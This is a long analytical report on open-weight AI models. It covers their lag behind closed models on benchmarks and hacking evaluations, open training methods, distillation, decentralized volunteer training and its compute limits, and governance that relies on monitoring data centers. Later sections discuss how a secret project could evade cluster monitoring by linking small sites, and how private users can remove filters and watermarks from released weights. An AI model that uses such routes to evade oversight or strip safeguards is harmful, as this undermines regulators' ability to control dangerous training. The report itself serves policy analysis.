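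A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so release-day figures show open models at their closest. Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 (2025) was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 (July 2026) was 95 days behind, with no clear trend. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and the companies may have had better ones in private.

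Britain's AI Security Institute based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on two kinds of hacking test. In the first, models had five tries at each of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as reverse engineering. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second test simulated a company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 sequential steps. The institute thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

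AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks to test on. A model may also stall because it lacks a particular hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The newsletter Import AI (2026) leans toward a more general explanation, that open models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones.

The institute warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first evidence was mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved attacking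 the software inside the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

By December it was fairly clear that open communities were mainly spreading the frontier. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5, the leading closed model in June, on three new networks. Moonshot released the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, so the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same while both have become more capable.

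### Why the lag depends on the test

CAISI used a statistical method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θ*_i* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*_j*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*_i* − δ*_j*)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, which here come from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On the scale CAISI publishes, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten, which raises a 50 percent chance to 91 percent. CAISI found by this method that GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, but level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months.

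The individual scores vary much more:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Fixing real software problems (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine (public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

The science questions barely separate the models because all of them score close to the maximum. It also matters whether a test is public, because public questions and close imitations of them easily end up in training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did much worse than even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's non-public programming test, which developers can't train on.

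*How far behind are open models* looked for this effect across 17 benchmarks. For each one, the analysis set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model an open model reached each score. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Part of this difference could come from how the tests are run. To keep their questions secret, several testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the models through outside companies, which sometimes degrade the models' performance slightly. Some supposedly private tests had also leaked to closed developers, which would exaggerate the gap. The analysis nonetheless suggests that the gap on real work is probably even larger, because developers of every kind train their models on tasks that resemble tests.

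There is some evidence that open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that needed broader judgment. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

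Researchers disagree more about whether the gap is closing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, finds that the gap peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a closed company makes a leap, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next leap. They argue that each cycle takes half as long as the one before. Open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. But if that era starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their own tests, the catch-up took six months.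 Three cycles are also too few to establish a law.

In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one popular index and projected that the gap between open models and the frontier would reach zero on that date. The prediction was partly a joke, since the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

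Other groups' averages are near Dborin's flat line. Epoch AI puts the mean lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. However, an average is the wrong number for planning against a particular danger. For example, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate hacking index in October.

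These figures show how soon an ability becomes public, but not who made it possible. Developers who follow also have an easier job. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 and Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later, at 148.2. It estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about a tenth as many. Better methods account for some of that difference, and several of them came from outside the leading companies.

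### Muon, from a speed contest to trillion-weight models

In 2024 Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model had 124 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and contestants had to reach a fixed accuracy on eight Nvidia processors. Anyone could submit code, and anyone with the hardware could rerun it. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start to under three minutes by late 2025.

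The most influential entry was Muon, a new optimizer. An optimizer updates a model's weights during training, based on how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts the update for each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as one object.

An update matrix *M* can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain separate directions of change and Σ contains their strengths. Often a few directions are so strong that the model hardly learns anything along the others. Muon orthogonalizes *M*, which means replacing it with something close to *UV*ᵀ. This keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal.

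Breaking down a large matrix exactly is slow, so Muon scales *M* down to a matrix *X* and repeats this calculation five times:

*X* ← 3.4445 *X* − 4.7750 (*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315 (*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

It uses only matrix multiplication, which AI processors do very quickly. Suppose *M* has two directions, one 100 times as strong as the other. After scaling, their strengths are about 1 and 0.01, and after five rounds both are about 0.70.

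Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer made the record for the small model 1.35 times faster. They also trained a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $175 of computing. Jordan has said he trusts only speed contests as evidence that an optimizer works. He has a point, because researchers can make a new method look good in a paper by tuning the old one badly, while contestants have every reason to start from the best existing code.

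It still wasn't obvious that Muon would work on models thousands of times larger. Moonshot made two changes that helped, the first of which was to step size. In an orthogonalized matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns, a typical number is about 1/√max(*A*, *B*), so larger matrices would change more slowly. Moonshot multiplies the update by 0.2√max(*A*, *B*), which brings the typical number to 0.2 for any matrix. This is similar to AdamW, so developers can reuse settings they already know. PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build models, now offers both Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

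The second change dealt with attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier word matters for predicting the next one. With Muon, the attention scores sometimes grew so large that they risked ruining the training. Moonshot's variant, MuonClip, shrinks the weights that produce these scores whenever the scores pass a limit. In 2025 Moonshot used MuonClip to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the contest model.

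Others then adopted the improved version. *Gram Newton-Schulz* lists Z.ai's GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon, and speeds up the orthogonalizing step, which needs rapidly more computation as the matrix grows. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained mainly with Muon and Moonshot's limit on attention scores. The model's developers also divided the work so that each matrix is orthogonalized by one processor instead of by all of them.

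Muon is a good example of open research advancing what large models can do, though hobbyists played a fairly small part. Several of the inventors were professional researchers, and Moonshot paid to find out what failed at large scale. Jordan later joined OpenAI. Closed companies rarely say which optimizer they use, so the public record may understate how much they have borrowed from open research.

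### YaRN, from forum posts to long documents

YaRN came more directly from hobbyists. In 2023 Meta's open models could read only a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and people who ran them at home wanted longer stories and conversations. A hobbyist known as kaiokendev showed that compressing the numbers that mark each token's position could extend this limit, and researchers at Meta independently published much the same idea. A user called bloc97 then posted a better version on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and others there improved on it. Bloc97, whose name is Bowen Peng, wrote up the resulting method as YaRN that August with Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, Honglu Fan of EleutherAI and Enrico Shippole.

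These models encode a token's position by grouping the numbers that represent the token into pairs and rotating each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle that grows with the position. In Llama 2, the fastest of the 64 pairs makes a full turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Llama 2 was trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, so the slowest pair never made more than a thirteenth of a turn. In a passage of 65,536 tokens, it would reach angles that never occurred in training.

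The simple remedy divides every position by 16, so that the longer passage fits within the range used in training. But this cuts the fastest hand's movement from 57 degrees per token to less than 4, and the model has trouble telling neighboring words apart. YaRN instead slows each hand according to how many turns it originally made in 4,096 tokens. Hands that made less than one full turn slow down by the full factor of 16, those that made more than 32 keep their old speed, and those in between slow down by an intermediate amount. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², where *s* is the extension factor, to keep attention concentrated over the longer text. For *s* = 16, the multiplier is about 1.63.

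After this change, a model needs only a little further training. Peng and colleagues reported that YaRN needed a tenth as many training tokens as earlier methods, and they extended Llama 2's context window to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek later used YaRN for DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot for Kimi K2, and OpenAI for gpt-oss. Anonymous forum users had solved a problem that well-funded companies also cared about, but they needed Meta's weights to test the idea.

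### Methods that make models cheaper

Other open work adds little to what the best model can do but lets many more people use it. In March 2023, soon after the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which could run it on an ordinary laptop. The compressed GGUF copies of Qwen and Kimi use a file format from that project. Researchers at Berkeley developed vLLM, which lets one set of processors serve many users efficiently.

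QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published in 2023, did the same for fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 12 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer stores the proposed changes and the optimizer's records along with the model. For a model with 65 billion weights, that comes to 780 gigabytes. QLoRA combines LoRA with four-bit compression, so a model of that size can be fine-tuned on one 48-gigabyte processor.

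These methods make publishing a model's weights much more consequential, because a dangerous model that only a data center could run today may need much less hardware a year later, even though it hasn't become any more capable. They also let more people experiment, which is how YaRN came about.

### What the family trees show

There is little evidence that the community is steadily improving on its base models, despite the huge number of derivatives. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open-weight models and found that only 23 beat every earlier open model. It credits DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, all companies that train their own base models, with the recent narrowing of the gap.

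In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg used methods from evolutionary biology to trace family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compare their descriptions, licenses and other recorded traits. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people keep changing models in the same few directions. Derived models tended to shift from many languages toward English only, their descriptions became shorter and more often came from templates, and their licenses tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the parent's license. These changes suggest adaptation to common uses rather than a search for greater ability, though the study didn't measure ability directly.

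Derivative models also descend from only a few base models. In Hugging Face's spring count, Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined, and Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated". Many of the derivatives are compressed files that can at best match the original. Volunteers would struggle to build a new base model, since none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with full information about its training data.

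### How much depends on closed models

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The student model learns from finished solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error. rico03's imitation of Claude was a tiny example, and large companies can do the same with millions of answers.

In January 2025, DeepSeek used distillation to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on examples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead gave the same Qwen model a long course of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets rewarded for correct answers, it solved 47 percent. Training on a stronger model's examples can therefore help more than extensive reinforcement learning. Both models had open weights, so a community doesn't always need a closed model for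 distillation.

Chinese developers have probably learned from closed models too, but how much is uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its logs. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the amount Moonshot used in the main training of Kimi K2. The Qwen experiment suggests that even a small amount of text can matter a great deal late in training.

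The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. It treats Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the charge, presumably because a distilled model would be strong only where it had the original's answers to learn from. But a model trained less on hacking would show the same pattern, and Kimi K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within months.

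If the leading closed companies stopped improving their models, open developers would lose a supply of good answers to train on and, perhaps more importantly, the knowledge that a particular advance is possible. Cloutier and colleagues give reverse-engineering as much weight as distillation in explaining why open models catch up. Progress would probably slow, but it's hard to see why it would end. DeepSeek had already trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked solutions, and Muon and YaRN did not depend on a closed model's answers.

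Money might be a tighter limit. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap is "more of an economics question" than one of ability. Closed companies may be able to improve their models directly from users' feedback, and their revenue pays for the next round of training. A developer gets no feedback or revenue from someone who downloads its model and runs it privately.

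### AI agents that improve the recipe

AI agents now also do some of the public research. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that anyone with one suitable processor can use. An agent edits the training code of a small language model and runs it for five minutes. It keeps the change if the model has improved, then tries another. Karpathy left an agent working on his own training code for about two days. It found about 20 improvements that also held for a larger model, and together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

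An 11 percent saving is smaller than Muon's, but it took very little human work, and thousands of people can run the same loop and share what they find. In his instructions, Karpathy suggests using a closed agent such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex, so for now this kind of open progress may also depend on closed companies. That dependence should weaken as open-weight agents improve. The small scale of the experiments would be harder to overcome. Muon won its contest on eight processors, and the problem with attention scores became serious only when Moonshot tried Muon on much larger models.

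## Whether volunteers could pool enough computing power to train a near-AGI model

Volunteers would have to connect their machines over the internet to train models as large as Moonshot's. Several groups have trained models this way, and the best so far is about as good as a model Meta released in 2023. Getting enough processors now looks harder than making them work together.

### Why training normally needs fast links

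At each training step, a model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors. The result, called the gradient, has one number for every weight. To share the work, developers usually give each machine a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients before the next step so the copies stay identical. Dedicated cables make this averaging quick inside a data center.

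A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows what would happen over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and each gradient number takes up 32 bits. Sending one set and receiving another would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second,

or about eight days. DeepSeek's training needed roughly 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last about 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, volunteers would have to settle for a model of about 600 million weights, a forty-fifth the size of Qwen3.8-27B.

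### Four ways around the problem

Participants (or peers) can exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each peer starts from the same model, trains alone for many steps and then calculates how far each of its weights has moved. The peers average these movements, apply the average to the shared model and start again. In the simplest version, the new shared model is the average of everyone's models. In the researchers' tests, peers could take up to 500 steps alone with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

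The loss grows with the number of peers, because each one's copy drifts in its own direction. Going from one peer to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, *n* peers need

1.5^(log₈ *n*)

times the computation of a single data center to reach the same quality. For 10,000 peers that is a factor of six. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it does stretch a result from eight peers a very long way.

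Most of the numbers in an update are small, so a peer can send less data by leaving them out and rounding the rest. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, which divides each matrix into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146-fold. The peer stores what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so small changes that keep moving a weight in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send.

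DiLoCo requires each peer to hold the whole model. At about 12 bytes of memory per weight, training a 72-billion-weight model takes around 860 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has. The start-up Pluralis Research instead gives each machine a few of the model's layers, and each machine passes its intermediate results to the next. This works better for large models than for small ones. Doubling a model's width doubles the data the machines send but quadruples the calculation they do between messages, so slow connections delay them less. Pluralis also compresses the messages up to 100-fold.

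In reinforcement learning, volunteers can generate the model's attempts at problems while a central group of machines updates the weights. The attempts take a lot of computing to generate, but they are only text, which is easy to upload. Volunteers also have to download new weights occasionally. For a 32-billion-weight model, that means 64 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes on a fast home connection of 500 megabits per second. However, they can keep working with a copy that is two to five updates old.

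Developers can combine most of these methods. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have let the organizers of INTELLECT-1, an early run, train a model eight times as large, and that sending updates while the processors were still working would have roughly doubled that size. Computation grows with the square of model size because larger models also need more text, so the two changes together would allow a run with about 256 times as much computation. Slow connections no longer look like the main obstacle, though nobody has tested all the methods together at that scale, and some may not work.

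### What the runs have produced

Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 groups of eight processors. Nous Research followed with Consilience 40B on its Psyche network. In both cases the organizers chose who could take part. Covenant AI let anyone join Covenant-72B through Bittensor, which paid contributors in tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compared the three with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a conventional data center:

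| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam with four answers per question, so guessing would score 25 percent. Consilience did no better than guessing, and it scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on the six other tests in the comparison. Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 on some tests and lost on others, though it was trained on little more than half as much text. The models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links. It does show that a decentralized run can produce a competent model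 by the standards of 2023.

INTELLECT-1 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI puts its ability at about 98 on the index where GPT-5 scores 150. That is low, but about the same as a small Qwen model trained in the usual way with a similar amount of computing.

Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers split across machines, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network. Both models are small, but these projects come closest to the popular idea of hobbyists lending their own graphics cards.

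Contributors to Covenant-72B were better equipped, since each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center processors. In each round, they trained separately for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates, which took 70 seconds on average, so the processors were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, was 82 percent. A validator tested a sample of Covenant-72B's updates to see whether they improved the model. It also checked whether each update helped more with the text the validator had assigned to that contributor or with other text. If it helped more with the other text, the contributor got a negative score for probably having copied someone else's work.

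At least 70 peers contributed at some point, but each round was capped at 20 and averaged about 17. Although peers were paid in tokens, fewer joined than the organizers had planned for, so the organizers had to extend the training schedule to process enough text.

A home connection would have been slow for this run, but possibly usable. After compression, each peer had to upload about two gigabytes per round, which takes four and a half minutes at 60 megabits per second. It also had to download up to 37 gigabytes of updates from the other peers. Lidin and colleagues say each node's downloads were limited to 500 megabits per second, but at that speed 37 gigabytes would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. Perhaps the limit applied to each of a peer's eight processors.

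The largest decentralized reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI found was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, using about four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights. But the run started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba. For the larger INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used remote-style reinforcement learning but ran everything centrally. Epoch AI thinks this will help make larger decentralized runs possible. It may also mean that even a company specializing in decentralized training found a data center more practical for its strongest model.

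One donor can also provide more computing power than a whole network of contributors. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, started training a 535-billion-weight model in August 2026 and published its code, data and training logs as it went. The run depends on processors donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) describes 11 Nvidia systems with 792 processors in total, and a planned 2.7 × 10^24 operations over about three months. That is more than five times as many operations as Covenant-72B's contributors managed.

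### How far behind volunteers are

Developers estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the gradient takes another four. For Covenant-72B this gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. Applied to a run the size of Covenant-72B, that ratio implies that the largest models took around 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations to train.

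A year later, Anthropic gave a lower figure for its own models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, counting reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many took considerably fewer, and outsiders had generally guessed higher.

"Most" allows for exceptions, though. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates training compute, made this point in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. He thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more, and uses 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5.

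Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and closing a gap of *G* would take ln *G* ÷ ln 4 years. Catching up with a fixed target takes less time, ln *G* ÷ ln 20 years, because the target doesn't move:

| Target | Operations | Gap | Years to catch a moving frontier | Years to reach a fixed target |
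|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 200 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Nesov's figure for Fable 5 | 3 × 10^26 | 600 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's frontier in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

Epoch AI estimated that volunteers would need five and a half years to close a gap of about 2,000-fold in computing power, and concluded that they were unlikely to catch up this decade. With Anthropic's lower figure, the date would be around the start of 2030, counting from the publication of Covenant-72B in March 2026. A network might match the computing power used to train most current Claude models before the end of 2027, but the frontier would have advanced by then.

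These dates depend almost entirely on the 20-fold trend, which there are good reasons to doubt. Much of the growth came from a tiny base, when adding a few dozen processors could multiply the total. Covenant-72B, in March 2026, used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did in December 2024, which works out to a little more than fivefold growth a year. That is almost exactly the frontier's rate, so the gap would hardly close. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they fit poorly with the claim in Brukhman (2026), *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, that decentralized networks are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China.

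The gap in computing power may overstate the gap in ability, though. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding start-up Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model at predicting unseen text with about a fiftieth of the training computation. The run took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, about half as many as GPT-3, and cost around $500,000. Covenant-72B's contributors used three times as many operations as Magic. With Magic's method, they might have trained a base model comparable to some of the best open ones, rather than to Llama 2.

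So volunteers could gain more from a better training recipe than from several years of recruiting. They would have to learn or rediscover it, and the resulting base model would still need extensive reinforcement learning before it could do long tasks. Better recipes also make it easier for volunteers to match today's best models than to catch up with future ones, because the leading companies are improving their own recipes and can apply them to far larger training runs.

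### How large the pool could get

Clark (Import AI's author) notes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 processors, while companies train their frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands. At the speed Covenant's peers achieved, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need about 2,900 peers working at once, or some 23,000 B200s. This estimate leaves out the extra computation needed when the work is spread across peers. By the rule that the required computation grows 1.5 times with each eightfold increase in peers, 2,900 peers would need nearly five times the computation of a single data center.

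Enough processors exist. In late 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100s, and the largest data centers held about 300,000, or less than 2 percent of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total. But much of the rest belongs to cloud companies with paying customers, so a volunteer network would have to use idle processors or pay the market rate.

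To gauge how much computing power people might contribute, Epoch AI looked at two older networks. The first, Folding@home, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that rate, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and about 40 times the amount used for Covenant-72B, but a fifth of 10^26.

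Even that is an optimistic forecast for AI. Folding@home's volunteers could each work on a separate piece of a simulation, without sharing updates to one enormous model. If 100,000 home machines trained a model with DiLoCo, the same rough rule gives a ninefold loss, so the 2 × 10^25 operations would do about as much training as 2 × 10^24 without the loss. Most of the machines would also have too little memory to hold the model, so the organizers would have to split it across machines.

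The second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose machines and buildings Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt and could perform 3 × 10^27 operations in a training run, well above every target in the table. Bitcoin's machines are useless for training AI, so the comparison shows only how much strangers will invest in a shared network when it pays. Bitcoin miners receive a currency that many people want to hold. To attract investment on that scale, an AI network would need either a token with similar appeal or paying customers.

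Epoch AI concludes from these examples that networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times. It also gives Covenant AI's network a speed of 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. These figures are inconsistent, because at that speed the network would already have been more than a third as fast as Folding@home. The details in *Covenant-72B* imply a speed of about 7 × 10^16 operations per second, which is consistent with the 30-to-3,000 range and would make the leading data centers roughly 4,000 times faster than the network.

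At 20-fold growth a year, the largest runs would reach Folding@home's level in little more than a year, and would then need investment on Bitcoin's scale to keep growing. Volunteers donating spare capacity therefore seem unlikely to train a near-AGI model from scratch, unless someone finds a way to do it with far less computation than companies use today. A network that pays its contributors well has a better chance, but it would have to raise billions of dollars.

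Volunteers could more plausibly finish someone else's model. If Moonshot or Alibaba released a model somewhat short of AGI, a network could skip pretraining, the stage that takes the most computing power, and start with reinforcement learning, as Prime Intellect did with QwQ-32B. Each participant would still need to run the model. A 32-billion-weight model fits on a good home computer after compression, but Kimi K3 is far too large. The participants would probably be small companies, universities and people who rent servers, so many fewer could help than might want to.

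### Rules that depend on watching data centers

Many proposals for controlling AGI assume that dangerous training happens in a few large, visible places. A government can track chip shipments, find buildings with enormous power supplies and require their owners to report their activities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their processors, with independent auditors checking the figures. The companies would then move part of their computing from building better models to safety research and serving customers. A permissionless network has no company to make these disclosures, and an auditor would have to visit each peer to check them.

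Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training limits which models regulators can control by monitoring large data centers. Such monitoring won't prevent training runs small enough for a network to complete with pooled computing power. The limit for those runs is now roughly the size of the one that produced Covenant-72B, a model that poses no threat to anyone. A network as large as Folding@home would raise the limit to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

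That number is close to the thresholds regulators have been arguing about. Anthropic supported 10^26 operations as a starting point when it backed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the higher number alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, objected that the lower threshold would burden small developers. A Folding@home-sized run would fall between the two thresholds, but even under the lower one it might be unclear who had to provide the government with a safety plan.

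For now, efficient companies are a bigger problem for these rules than volunteers are. *backslashN's Shortform* raises a concern about Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make improvements in training methods public. The plan assumes that governments can monitor every cluster big enough to exploit those improvements. If 10^26 operations or fewer can produce a frontier model, a secret project needs a far smaller cluster than the planners thought. A commenter inferred that a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replied that the length depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. He estimated that this year's better methods cut the requirement for a model like Fable 5 to about a third, which is still 10^26 operations.

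A secret project could also use the volunteers' methods. Someone with 20 small sites could link them over ordinary internet connections instead of building one large site that would attract attention. Training this way is somewhat less efficient, but a government or a rich company could make up for that more easily than a group of hobbyists.

### Who could halt a run

Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but a few organizations could have interrupted the run. Covenant AI designed the system around a validator that chose which updates to accept each round, and its staff adjusted the settings during training. Cloudflare, the American internet company that stored the participants' updates, could have closed the accounts, and Bittensor's keyholders could have paused the payments.

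None of them could have made the interruption permanent, because Covenant AI published the final model and copies saved during training under the Apache license. A group that disagreed with a decision to stop could have taken the latest copy, set up its own validator and storage, and continued with about 17 suitable servers. Continuing would have been harder if the peers had split the model among themselves, as Pluralis does, because nobody would have had a complete copy unless the organizers had saved one.

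A larger training run is easier to stop. A group could easily find 17 replacement servers but not 2,900, and most owners of those 2,900 would be businesses renting out expensive equipment. Contributors may be anonymous to the network, but the companies that rent them processors usually know who they are billing. A run big enough to produce a near-AGI model from scratch would therefore need the cooperation of many companies that a government could identify. Reinforcement learning on a released model could involve far fewer companies, and the group doing it would already have the weights.

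## What happens to safeguards when thousands of people modify a model

A group that continues training someone else's model inherits its safeguards along with its abilities, but can remove the safeguards. How much protection remains depends mostly on where the developer put the safeguards. Filters that run alongside the model are the easiest to lose. Trained refusals are part of the weights but weak, while a subject the model never learned takes more work to add.

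### Which safeguards survive release

Companies that serve closed models run them with other software that may screen requests and answers. Staff can also close the account of a customer who keeps asking for help with a crime. A developer can publish the same filters with its model's weights, and a bank or hospital will probably want to use them. But anyone running the model privately can leave them out, as Casper and colleagues point out. They can also leave out watermarks, the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated.

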